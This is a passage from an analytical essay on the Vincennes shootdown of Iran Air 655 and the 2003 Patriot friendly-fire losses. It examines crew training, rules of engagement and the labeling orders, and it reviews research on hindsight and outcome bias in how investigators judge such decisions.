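Accounts of the 2003 shootdowns criticize the whole branch, and none portrays a Patriot commander as eager to fight. The RAF Board of Inquiry faulted the branch for training crews to fire early, and Hawley adds that the command climate reinforced that training.

Hawley writes that prewar training aimed mainly to certify crews for the duty rotation. Units measured success by whether a crew carried out a set procedure correctly, so a crew could pass without ever having to decide that the system was wrong. The Army's board of inquiry criticized this emphasis on rote drills over critical thinking. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), another article by Hawley, reports that the board also criticized Patriot's developers and users for their "fascination with and blind faith in technology."

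Inexperience was the other weakness. According to Hawley, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training after the 1991 Gulf War. He estimates that an operator needs several years of full-time work to become competent, but the Army's personnel system often moved people before then. Crews who arrived at an advanced training facility frequently needed remedial lessons before they could use it.

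Inexperience and trust can reinforce each other. Operators who have rarely seen a false track have little basis for doubting one, and if they follow a drill, they get little practice at investigating doubts. General Vane described the job to Hawley's organization as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." A drill can help operators in that minute if the track is real, but it doesn't prepare them to make the judgments they need to make when the track is false.

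Evidence from before the event supports this account better than it supports the claims about Rogers, because the Army made its decisions about crews and training in the years before the war. But Hawley's description of the command climate comes largely from work he did after the shootdowns. He gives no figures for how long the crews that fired had served together or how much training they had received.

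Culture also doesn't explain why some crews fired and others did not. The battery that held fire on the F/A-18 belonged to the same branch, and its officers had presumably learned the same drills. They had more time and perhaps more experience. Army personnel files could show whether the crews differed in experience, which would test Hawley's argument more directly than general accounts of the branch.

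The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, under which Patriot cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly consents. This would have prevented the launch at the F/A-18 if Hawley is right that the director meant only to prepare. It would help less if a crew believed a false label. Firing from the Vincennes already required the captain's consent in 1988, and Rogers gave it based on reports that nobody had checked.

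## Rules of engagement and identification rules

Rogers relied on unchecked reports when he fired, yet Fogarty found that he and his superior, Rear Admiral Less, had applied the rules of engagement correctly. If so, the rules may have been part of the cause. Even when a crew follows them, rules can lead to a shootdown because they determine what the crew initially assumes about an aircraft, whether the pilot has to prove he is harmless, and how long he has to do it.

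Under the rules in the Gulf, an airliner could easily end up in a situation where a captain had to decide whether to fire on it, but the rules do not explain why Rogers fired when other captains held back.

### The rules after the attack on the Stark

After the attack on the Stark in May 1987, US commanders in the Gulf received revised rules. Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense report that they clarified a captain's authority to act against hostile intent. A captain did not have to wait for someone to shoot at him, and he had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect his ship and crew, so holding fire could also be a failure of duty.

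The permission to fire first probably predated the attack. A standing order for the Middle East Force, the Navy's command in the Gulf, included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The order appears to date from 1985, judging by its number, and its passage on suicide attackers is dated September 1986. If the sentence is as old as the rest of the order, the 1987 revision mainly changed the emphasis.

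The rules required a captain to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile and firing, unless it had committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent. But a crew has to infer intent from behavior, and an airliner that flies toward a ship without answering the radio behaves much like an attacker. Censors blacked out parts of the rules on aircraft before the report's release, so outsiders cannot check exactly what counted as hostile intent.

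Iranian aircraft were a real danger to ships that year. On 2 February 1988, two Iranian F-4s fired missiles at a tanker about 30 miles from where the Vincennes would fire in July. On 18 April, the cruiser USS Wainwright fired at and damaged an F-4 that kept approaching after repeated warnings. If the captain had needed to be certain that the aircraft was hostile before firing, he might have waited too long.

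The Joint Chiefs of Staff also updated a notice to airmen, a published warning to pilots, on 8 September 1987. Pilots over the Gulf had to listen on a distress frequency and be ready to identify themselves and state their intentions. A pilot who did not answer or flew in a threatening manner could put his aircraft at risk. The State Department and the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) both reported that Iran's government had been sent the notice. According to Crowe, few airlines changed their routes.

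The notice placed the burden of proof on pilots. It is also good evidence that the danger was foreseeable, because US commanders had described the danger in writing ten months before the shootdown.

### The "assumed enemy" directive

From 14 May 1988, a separate order required crews to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown, assumed enemy" on their screens. The Vincennes joined the task force six days later, so Rogers probably inherited this order. The operator who first labeled Flight 655 was following the order.

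An airliner flying from Iran was as certain to receive the label as an F-14 was. The label therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 for telling them apart, and it should not have changed anyone's estimate of the threat. The order applied to all ten civil departures scheduled from Bandar Abbas on 3 July.

The crew gave the same label to at least two other aircraft that morning, both military. One was a C-130 transport that took off as the missiles were leaving the ship. The other was the Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft to the west. When the Vincennes challenged the P-3, its crew replied, as expected under the rules, that they were on a search mission and would stay away. Rogers's crew remained suspicious of it but did not fire. The pilot of the airliner, by contrast, had not answered the warning.

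There is little sign that the label directly influenced the decision to fire. Rogers gave investigators 16 reasons for declaring the aircraft hostile, and the label was not among them. Less did not mention it either. By 0650 the crew was calling the aircraft an F-14, which was a much stronger reason to fear it.

If the F-14 identification made no difference, as Crowe argued, then the "assumed hostile" label mattered more. Rogers would have had to treat any contact with that label as he would an F-14, so an airliner from Bandar Abbas that flew toward a US ship during a gunfight and did not answer warnings would have been in nearly as much danger as a fighter. Crowe meant to show that the crew's mistake did not matter, but his argument is also a serious criticism of the directive.

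On 5 August General Crist ordered a correction to the guidance that "all" tracks from Iran should receive the label, but he did not explain why. He also addressed the criteria for labeling a track as commercial, though censors removed most of that passage. Fogarty had recommended no change to the rules of engagement, and neither Crist nor Crowe objected, so those rules stayed the same.

### One track through the sequence

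The table follows Flight 655 through the rules and shows where an airliner could have escaped.

| Step | What the rule or order required | How an airliner could have left the sequence | Why Flight 655 did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, 0647 | The crew labels any track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy" | Someone matches it to a scheduled flight | It was 27 minutes late, and the supervisor found no match |
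| Warnings, from 0649 | The crew warns the aircraft by radio | The pilot answers or turns away | The pilot did neither |
| Range limit, 0651 | Rogers plans to fire at 20 miles | The pilot turns away before then | He had about 80 seconds, and may not have known |
| Permission, 0651 | Less agrees, if the ship warns the aircraft first | Less or his staff recognize the flight | They could not verify the report in time |
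| Firing, 0654 | The captain judges that an attack is imminent | He learns that the aircraft is climbing and answering only in Mode III | His crew told him the opposite |

Only a pilot who heard the warnings could use the second and third exits. UPI (1988) reported that ICAO's investigators found the airliner had no radio for the military distress frequency, so its crew could not have received the seven warnings sent on it. Fogarty had counted only five warnings on that frequency. Both investigations counted four on the international frequency, which the airline had instructed its crews to monitor.

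The British warship HMS Beaver recorded the warnings on the international frequency, but the Italian warship Espero, at about the same distance, did not hear them. Air traffic controllers in Bandar Abbas and Tehran either did not hear them or did not pass them on. The Vincennes could not easily call the controllers, because changing the preset frequency on its only suitable radio could take more than an hour.

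The controllers at Bandar Abbas could also have kept the airliner out of the encounter. They had previously warned airlines about fighting in the strait, but they did not warn Flight 655. Iran's military had previously told them about fighting, but Fogarty's findings do not record whether it did so on 3 July.

Under the Navy's standing order, crews whose radio calls failed were supposed to try other ways to attract the pilot's attention, such as pointing a missile radar at the aircraft, firing flares, flashing lights or firing warning shots. Few of these would have worked on an airliner 20 miles away, because airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects a missile radar, and visibility that morning was only 8 to 10 miles.

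The same order's paragraph on self-defense applied if the captain was "confident that the warning has been received" and the contact kept closing. Fogarty does not mention this condition in his opinions on the rules of engagement. He wrote that nobody can know whether an aircraft has heard a challenge unless it replies or turns away, so the condition, read strictly, could almost never hold for a silent aircraft. But a captain also had the right to defend his ship against an imminent attack, so the condition might not have stopped Rogers from firing.

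Less's permission offered little protection because the rules allowed a captain to declare an aircraft hostile if he had no time to consult his superiors. Less also relied on the Vincennes's report of an F-14 when he agreed to the plan. His staff kept airline schedules in an operations office but had not plotted the flights in the room where he was following the action.

A stricter rule could have required visual identification of the aircraft before the crew fired. No US fighter was close enough to identify Flight 655 by sight, so Rogers would have had to hold fire. In a real attack, waiting would have put the ship at greater risk unless the Navy kept fighters overhead. Fogarty instead proposed that airlines have their planes climb to at least 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf, because crews would probably not see a plane at that height as a threat.

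### Who could fire a Patriot

In 2003 the rules gave a Patriot battery more freedom to defend itself than to defend others, at least when it was cut off from headquarters. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems*, an MIT master's thesis (McCarthy, 2013), describes the chain of command for the Tornado shootdown. The battery reported to a battalion headquarters at Camp Doha in Kuwait, which reported to the land commander. An air operations center in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace but did not directly control the Patriot batteries at Camp Doha.

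Published accounts do not fully explain who had to authorize each kind of engagement. In Central Command's version of the F/A-18 shootdown, the battalion's command center ordered the launch. But the battery that shot down the Tornado could fire in self-defense without such an order, even though it had no data link to its battalion.

The exception made sense for an anti-radiation missile, which would have been aimed at the battery's own radar. A crew with one minute to act could not wait for an answer relayed by radio through another battery. But the exception also made authority to fire depend on the label on the screen, so when the system misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the crew had both a reason and the authority to fire.

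On the Vincennes, the "assumed enemy" label led the crew to issue warnings and request permission to fire. The Patriot crew needed only to query the track by IFF and decide whether to fire. A false label was therefore more dangerous in the Patriot battery, although the crew could still wait.

McCarthy looked for the safety limits that each level of command had failed to enforce, using a method developed by his thesis adviser, Nancy Leveson. It is based on the idea that an accident can happen even if every part works as intended. McCarthy criticized the battalion for letting the battery operate with Mode 4 IFF as its only way to identify friendly aircraft. The battery was protecting troops from missiles, which gave the battalion a reason to allow this, but it is unclear whether anyone there considered the risk to aircraft. McCarthy relied on the published British and American findings, so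 the thesis adds an interpretation but no new evidence about the crew.

### Restrictions after the 2003 losses

Commanders tightened control twice during the war. Hawley describes Patriot units putting their launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost. Trench Art, drawing on Lambeth's history of the war, reports that after the F/A-18 was lost, commanders barred crews from setting their launchers to fully automatic modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF. It is the only source here for those later restrictions.

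A ban on automatic firing would not stop a crew that believed a false label, and neither would the Weapon Safe setting that the Army added later. Unencrypted IFF would help only if the batteries had the codes and the aircraft's transponder worked. In the Tornado's case, the battery lacked the codes and the transponder had probably failed.

The Defense Science Board also recommended safe return corridors, routes where batteries could expect friendly aircraft. Flight 655 shows the weakness of this idea. The airliner was inside an established airway, but American captains could give its position little weight because Iranian military aircraft also used airways. A corridor protects an aircraft only if crews must treat its presence there as strong evidence that it is friendly.

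### Crews that held fire under the same rules

The frigate Sides worked under the same rules as the Vincennes, although she was in less danger, and her crew took several of the same steps. They pointed a missile radar at Flight 655, reported over the data link that they had weapons on the target, and gave the last warning on the international frequency. Her captain then judged the aircraft harmless under those rules.

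US ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges in the month before the shootdown, and crews challenged seven Iranian F-14s in the second half of that period. Fogarty does not mention any missile launch at an aircraft during that month, which suggests that the rules did not make crews fire automatically. But this evidence is weak, because many of the aircraft may have answered or turned away. To judge how much the rules restrained crews, we would need to know how many aircraft kept approaching without answering, which Fogarty does not report.

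The same objection applies to Patriot. The US and its allies deployed 62 batteries in 2003, but only two of their engagements brought down friendly aircraft. The battery that saw the symbol for another F/A-18 change to a missile symbol did not fire. Rules that many crews shared cannot explain why only some fired, though differences in danger and time to decide may partly explain it.

Rules are better at explaining how often crews face such decisions. With 62 batteries and 41,000 sorties, there were at most

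62 × 41,000 = 2,542,000

possible encounters between a battery and a friendly flight. The real number was much lower, because most flights never came near most batteries. Even so, a rule that fails very rarely can still cause a death if enough aircraft pass through it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the Defense Science Board suggested that commanders had deployed too many Patriots because of poor intelligence about Iraq's strength. If so, that decision also created more opportunities for a mistake.

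For the Gulf, one can estimate the yearly number of wrongful shootdowns by multiplying three figures: how many airliners the ships challenge, what share of them do not answer, and how often a crew then fires. The task force counted two challenges to airliners in a month, or about 24 a year. If half of those airliners did not answer and crews fired on one in 20 of the silent ones, the expected number would be

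24 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.6 a year,

or one about every 20 months. Only the first figure comes from the record, and one month is a small sample. Better labels could reduce the number of challenges, clearer warnings could reduce the share that go unanswered, and better checks in the CIC could reduce the chance of firing. Halving any of the three would halve the result.

### Whether blaming the rules excuses the crew

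Citing the rules does not excuse the crew, because the rules required judgment. Rogers was free to hold fire, as he did at 20 miles, and no rule required his crew to report a descent while their consoles showed a climb. Fogarty found that the engagement was within the rules "based upon the information presented to Captain Rogers," which leaves open whether the crew should have given him better information.

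The opposite objection, that blaming the crew protects those who wrote the rules, is stronger. The officers responsible for the "assumed enemy" order had seven weeks before the shootdown to reconsider it, while the Vincennes crew had seven minutes to decide, during a gunfight. In those seven weeks, the US embassy had to apologize for the British Airways near miss at Dubai. To help deal with civil traffic, the task force sent ships a flight schedule, but only five days before the shootdown.

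The officers who wrote the rules were also under pressure. The attack on the Stark had shown what could happen if a ship waited, and intelligence reports warned of suicide attacks. They could reasonably accept some risk to civilian aircraft to protect their crews. It is harder to defend an order that gave every flight from Iran the same label, or warnings that many airliners could not receive.

McCarthy's approach can still hold particular people responsible if it identifies their decisions, although finding failure at every level of command may seem to leave nobody in particular answerable. Someone chose to label every track from Iran as an assumed enemy, and someone let a Patriot battery operate without Mode 1 codes. Those officers can be responsible for their choices even if an operator is also responsible for misreading an altitude.

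## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of error

Everyone who has judged the crews, their commanders and the officers who wrote the rules knew what the missiles had hit. In experiments, knowing an outcome makes it seem somewhat more predictable than it was, and knowing that it was bad makes people rate the decision behind it as considerably worse. Some criticism of the Vincennes and Patriot crews should therefore carry less weight. But the experiments do not justify dismissing all of it, and the Navy's reviewers were lenient even though they also knew the outcome.

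### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

Research on hindsight bias grew partly out of the study of a military disaster. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalls that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his doctoral work. She had shown how hindsight led people to blame the Navy's commander, Kimmel, for missing signals buried in noise.

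*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments. In the first, about 370 students at two Israeli universities read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account had four possible outcomes. One group of students was not told the outcome. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of these four groups had false information. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

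These are the average estimates for the Gurkha war from one set of 100 students.

| Outcome | Students told nothing | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Across all the accounts, Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and the estimate rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Hearing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds participants gave it. If a reviewer who did not know the result would have given the Vincennes's unknown aircraft a 20% chance of being an airliner (odds of 1 to 4), doubling the odds would raise that chance to 33% (1 to 2). Rogers would look more careless at 33%, but it would still not be obvious that the aircraft was an airliner.

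The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant. According to one sentence in the account, British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, a reader who knows that Flight 655 was an airliner may consider its steady climb more relevant.

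In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they had not known it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. The third experiment most resembles the work of an investigating board, which has to decide what someone else could have foreseen. Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

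People's memories of their own predictions shift in the same direction. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events on the trips. Weeks or months later, they remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened. The same shift may have affected the men on the Sides who recalled suspecting that the aircraft was an airliner.

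### Baron and Hershey on the quality of decisions

Hindsight bias distorts people's estimates of how likely an outcome was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked whether knowing the outcome also changes how people rate a decision when they already know the odds.

Twenty undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably extend his life by five years, although 8% of patients died from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the students rated decisions 0.70 points higher after a success than after a failure. One pair, about treating a foot infection, showed almost no difference.

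Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, yet all four had rated the successes higher.

A reader of a medical case might suspect that the doctor knew something the description left out. To rule this out, the researchers had 40 other people judge choices between sums of money, with a fair roulette wheel deciding the result. When a gambler gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, people rated the decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. They also gave a lower rating to someone who took the $200 if they learned that the gamble would have paid off.

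That last finding matters for a captain who holds fire. If the aircraft attacks, reviewers may call his caution reckless, just as they may call firing reckless if the aircraft is an airliner, even though the odds he faced could be identical in both cases.

### How large the effects are

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's catalog of replications lists a success by Chen and colleagues in 2021 and two failures. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. The other, by Pinto in 2024, also examined depressive symptoms and reported its result in nearly the same words, so the two may not be independent.

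Christensen-Szalanski and Willham combined 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* (1991) and found a small overall hindsight effect, which varied with how familiar people were with the task. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (2004) and found a similar overall effect.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) tested outcome bias by repeating the heart-surgery case with 692 people recruited online. Each person read only one version, in which either the physician or the patient had chosen the operation and it had either succeeded or failed.

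The usual measure of such effects is d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers (their standard deviation). Christensen-Szalanski and Willham reported a correlation, r = 0.17, which converts to

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.35.

The last column of the table converts d into the approximate chance that a randomly chosen person who knew the outcome, or who read about a success, gave a higher figure than a randomly chosen person from the other group. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. The conversion assumes that answers in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread.

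| Source | Bias | Sample | d | Chance of the higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | Hindsight | 122 studies | 0.35 | 60% |
| Guilbault and colleagues | Hindsight | 95 studies | 0.39 | 61% |
| Chen and colleagues | Hindsight | 890 people | 0.60 | 66% |
| Seda and colleagues | Hindsight | 431 people | 0.12 | 53% |
| Aiyer and colleagues, physician's decision | Outcome | 345 people | 1.10 | 78% |
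| Aiyer and colleagues, patient's decision | Outcome | 347 people | 0.77 | 71% |

On these figures, outcome bias looks like the bigger danger for an inquiry, although the large effects come from a single medical story. It may also be harder to correct, because many people do not consider it a mistake. Only 44 of about 700 participants in Aiyer and colleagues' study said the outcome should not count when judging the decision, and even they rated the decision higher after a success.

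All of these volunteers read a short text about strangers, whereas an investigating board spends weeks with the evidence and has to defend its reasoning. These differences might reduce the bias, or they might give the board more evidence to interpret in light of the outcome.

### Broude and Levy's wartime decisions

The closest military evidence comes from Broude and Levy's *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law* (2019). They gave people descriptions of military decisions and varied what happened to civilians. *How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019) describes the study and includes comments from Levy.

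Participants read three hypothetical situations, one inspired by an airstrike in northern Afghanistan in September 2009. Taliban fighters had stolen two NATO fuel trucks, which became stuck on a river bank, and scores of local people came to siphon off the fuel. An American jet bombed the trucks at the request of German forces, killing up to 142 people, most of them civilians. German prosecutors cleared the officers who had called in the strike after finding that neither knew civilians were present.

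For each situation, some participants read that civilians had died and others that none had. The commander knew the same facts in both versions, so the legal answer should have been the same. But most participants leaned toward calling the attack lawful if they read that no civilians had died and unlawful if they read that some had.

The participants were students in Israel with combat experience, students in Israel without it, students in Melbourne, and officers of the Australian Defence Force. All four groups showed the bias, but the students with combat experience showed the least, and the Australian officers also showed comparatively little. Broude and Levy cautiously conclude that people with operational experience may be less prone to outcome bias than legal experts. Furze gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the shift, so his account supports the direction of the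 effect but can't be used to estimate how far a real board's judgment might be skewed.

A small shift in approval can have more than one cause. Suppose veterans approve 95% of attacks when no civilians die and 90% when some do, while other people approve 70% and 50%. The veterans' approval falls by 5 points and the others' by 20. The veterans may be better at setting the outcome aside, or they may approve of nearly every attack and have little room to shift. To tell these apart, researchers would need to include attacks that were unreasonable from the start and see whether the veterans rejected them.

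Job experience does not always remove outcome bias. Dolan (2024), in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, reports that the outcomes of simulated flight scenarios significantly swayed pilots' evaluations of the decisions made in them.

### How an investigation creates hindsight

Even a careful investigation can add to hindsight bias. To explain a shootdown, investigators isolate one track from everything the crew was handling, arrange its readings in order and look for the moment when someone could have identified the aircraft correctly. The crew had no reason to treat that track as the most important one until it was already close.

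The safety researcher David Woods and colleagues wrote that knowing the outcome "trivializes the situation confronting the practitioners and makes the correct choice seem crystal clear." A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper quotes this passage.

The table compares what a reader of Fogarty's reconstruction can see with what the Vincennes crew had in front of them.

| What the reconstruction shows | What the crew had at the time |
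|---|---|
| Altitude rising from 900 to 12,950 feet | One number at a time on a console readout, and no altitude on the large screens |
| Only Mode III replies from Flight 655 | A Mode II reply on a separate panel, which the identification supervisor took to be from the same aircraft |
| More than 20 presses of the button requesting a missile radar, and an authorization that never came | One operator who got no response, and another officer who had not completed his part |
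| Five presses of the wrong weapon button | A prompt that kept returning while the ship was in a gunfight |
| A five-second selection of track 4474 | A number that had belonged to the unknown aircraft a few minutes earlier |

The button presses illustrate the problem of hindsight. A reader sees both halves of the failed radar request at once and knows what was missing, while the operator pressing the button saw only that nothing happened. No one would care about the selection of 4474 if a different theory of the shootdown had not made it interesting years later.

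The tapes also lack the console actions of Rogers and his two senior officers, whose attention mattered most. They show that the system held the correct altitude at 06:53, but not whether any of the three had it in front of him. A reader who sees the altitude in the record can easily imagine that all three did.

Once investigators have a complete list of cues, they will almost always find one that the crew missed. Suppose an engagement contains 20 useful cues and a careful crew catches each with a probability of 90%. The chance that this crew misses at least one is

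1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

If there are 20 cues, a careful crew that catches each one 90% of the time will probably miss at least one, and a careless crew that catches each one 60% of the time almost certainly will. Finding a missed cue therefore barely distinguishes the two crews. The number of missed cues distinguishes them better, since the careful crew would miss two on average and the careless crew eight. These figures are invented and assume that the cues are independent, but they show why a fair inquiry should also count what the crew got right. On the Vincennes, the supervisor checked the airline schedule, a colleague queried the aircraft again, an officer suggested that it was commercial, and Captain Rogers held fire when it was 20 miles away.

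Missing some cues still deserves criticism, because their importance did not depend on the outcome. The clearest example is altitude, which the crew was already reading out in warnings to the aircraft. They also knew that an attacker was likely to descend, so when the adviser heard of a sudden descent, he already had good reason to glance at his own console. The identification supervisor's mistake is more forgivable, because it is easier to see that the false code could have come from a parked aircraft after someone has explained it.

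### Local rationality

Woods and his colleague Richard Cook proposed that investigations start instead from local rationality, the principle that people act sensibly given their knowledge, goals and attention at the time. Sidney Dekker, who writes guides for accident investigators, draws from it the practical rule that if an action looks senseless, the investigator has not yet understood the situation in which it made sense.

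The adviser's failure to check the altitude is an example. He was overloaded, he had heard shipmates identify an F-14, and checking a report took time that he might need to protect the ship. He testified that he relied on people he trusted, which made sense in those conditions.

An investigator who concludes only that the adviser failed to check will probably recommend more discipline, but one who follows the adviser's reasoning will ask why the officer responsible for verifying reports also had to work the radio. Fogarty's recommendation to stop using the adviser as a radio talker and Crowe's recommendation to have important reports confirmed both fit the second approach.

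But local rationality can explain nearly any action. A man who drives home drunk also does what makes sense to him, since he feels fine and wants to get to bed. If every action makes sense to the person taking it, the principle can't separate a reasonable mistake from a reckless one, and investigators can use it to excuse whoever they like.

Dekker and others would answer that they mean to explain actions, not justify them. That distinction is fair, but an explanation still needs evidence, and an investigator should be able to name a finding that would prove it wrong. For example, if records of the adviser's console actions had survived and showed that he had opened the altitude readout seconds before passing on the report, trust in his shipmates would no longer explain what he did. Without those records, the explanation is plausible but rests mainly on the adviser's testimony.

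Another check is to ask whether an equally qualified person would have done the same, but this only helps if the people answering do not know the outcome. Aiyer and colleagues found that participants who read about a successful operation were more likely to think that most people would have chosen it than those who read about a failure (an average of 4.04 against 3.78 on a five-point scale). A panel of captains who know about Flight 655 may therefore underestimate how many of them would have fired, and a simulator would give a better answer.

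### The legal standard

The law of war also judges a commander by the situation at the time, but it requires more than sincerity. Corn (2024), a law professor who once headed the US Army's law-of-war branch, writes in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that a commander must weigh the information reasonably available to him before attacking. A commander who turns out to be wrong has broken the law only if his mistake came from unreasonable decision-making.

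The same principle applies to attacks that harm nobody. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, someone who launches an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm commits a crime even if the harm never happens. Someone who reasonably expects no such harm does not commit that crime, however many people die. For the separate crime of attacking civilians, prosecutors must prove that the attacker intended to target civilians. A crew that believed it was firing at an F-14 would not meet that definition. The statute was adopted ten years after Flight 655 was shot down, so this only illustrates how the rule works.

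A commander is responsible for what he should reasonably have known as well as for what he did know, so a reviewer has to decide, with hindsight, how important each unchecked fact would have seemed. Fischhoff's students rated facts as more relevant when the facts fitted the outcome they had heard. A reviewer who knows that the aircraft was an airliner may likewise decide that any reasonable captain would have asked about its altitude and IFF replies. The law forbids him to judge by the result, but knowing the result can still affect what he thinks a reasonable captain would notice.

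One way to apply the rule to Rogers is to imagine that both missiles had missed. Flight 655 would have landed in Dubai, but his decision would have been the same. Any criticism that would still hold, such as that nobody checked the report of a descent, is about the decision itself. If a criticism seems much weaker without the 290 deaths, it is partly a reaction to them.

### When an outcome is fair evidence

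Outcomes are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a decision-maker often knows things that someone evaluating the decision does not, and that a bad outcome can then be a sensible reason to suspect a bad decision. Corn similarly says that the damage from an attack in war can be evidence of a violation but is rarely conclusive.

Suppose half of all crews check their information well and half check it poorly. A crew of the first kind wrongly shoots down an airliner in one doubtful encounter in 1,000, and a crew of the second kind in five in 1,000. If all we know is that a crew shot down an airliner, the chance that it checks poorly is

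5 / (5 + 1) ≈ 83%.

Raising the estimate from 50% to 83% because of the outcome is rational. But if investigators then recover a full record of what the crew checked, they can answer the question directly from that record and should not count the crash a second time.

The Vincennes falls between these two situations. The tapes show how long the identification supervisor left the gate over the airfield, so the deaths add nothing to what we know about his care. The adviser's console actions are missing, so the outcome is still slight evidence of how careful the adviser was. The strength of that evidence depends on how often careful crews make the same mistake, which nobody has measured.

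Investigators can learn more from repeated outcomes than from a single one. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. This gave General Vane good reason to suspect that something was wrong with the system or its training, but much less reason to conclude that a particular operator had been careless.

The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *Hindsight bias is not a bias* (2019), arguing that learning the outcome can rationally change someone's view of what the earlier evidence supported, because they may have misjudged it the first time. This is a reasonable defense of a person who raises his own estimate after the event. It applies less well to the students in Fischhoff's third experiment, who had to guess what other people had answered. Their guesses were too high regardless of what the evidence supported.

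### Evaluators who share the crew's side

Fogarty and Crowe both defended Rogers's decision to fire from the Vincennes, although they knew that 290 civilians had died. Outcome bias predicts that people who knew this would judge the decision harshly.

One explanation is that the reviewing officers followed the legal standard and disregarded the deaths. Another is loyalty, separate from any institutional interest, since all the officers belonged to the armed forces that had fired. Aiyer and colleagues cite Mackie and Ahn (1998), who found that outcomes influenced people's perceptions of their own group when they were good for the group but not when they were bad for it. If that holds for military reviewers, they may show outcome bias when judging foreign crews but very little when judging their own.

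Officers could test their judgment by rereading the record with the countries swapped, so that an Iranian cruiser in a gunfight off the American coast shoots down an American airliner after the cruiser's crew reports that the plane is descending. If they would still call the captain prudent, their verdict on Rogers probably reflects a principle; otherwise, it depends less on principle than they think.

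Hawley suspects that hindsight shaped the Army board's finding on aborting the Patriot missiles. The suspicion is reasonable, because the board knew that the target was an F/A-18, but the board could still have been right for sound reasons. Whether it was right depends on what the crew's displays showed in the seconds after launch and how long a trained crew needs to react to that information. A simulator could measure the reaction time.

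### What reduces the bias

Telling people to ignore the outcome does very little to reduce its effect on their judgment. The distortions in Fischhoff's second and third experiments were only slightly smaller than in his first, and neither reduction was statistically significant. Telling a board to avoid hindsight is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Considering other outcomes seems to work better. Arkes and colleagues (1988) told neuropsychologists which of several diagnoses was correct and then asked how likely each had been. Those who first had to give a reason each diagnosis might be right showed less hindsight bias. A board could do the same by writing down, before it judges anyone, how the evidence would have fitted an attacking F-14.

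Seeing both results of the same decision may also reduce outcome bias. In the original heart-surgery experiment, each student judged both versions, and success raised the rating by 0.90 points for the physician and 0.25 for the patient. When Aiyer and colleagues showed each person only one version, the differences were 1.36 and 0.86. Many of the original students said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The comparison is rough because the first study had only 20 participants from a different population, but it suggests that people are more consistent when they can see that the decision is the same. Levy similarly proposes exposing the Australian officials who review military cases to good outcomes as well as bad ones.

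Other ways of reducing these biases have some support. According to Aiyer and colleagues, Sezer and colleagues (2016) reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a rating. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń's study of how people assign blame, tested three ways of reducing hindsight bias. Some were promising, but not all worked.

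Blind review would avoid the problem, because reviewers cannot be biased by a result they do not know. The students in Fischhoff's experiments who learned no outcome were in effect blind reviewers. A military board can rarely work this way, because it is convened in response to the deaths and most naval officers already know about Flight 655. But it could have one team establish what each console displayed and when, change the names and places, and mix the case with real attacks and false alarms that ended harmlessly. Experienced officers would then decide whether to fire in each case, in the time the crew had. If most of them fired on the disguised airliner, it would be hard to defend calling the original crew careless.

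Levy also warns that people who expect to be judged in hindsight, including commanders, tend to choose the safer course. On a warship, it may not be clear which course is safer, because a captain who fears an inquiry into shooting down an airliner may wait too long to fire on a real attacker.

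## What investigating institutions had to gain or lose

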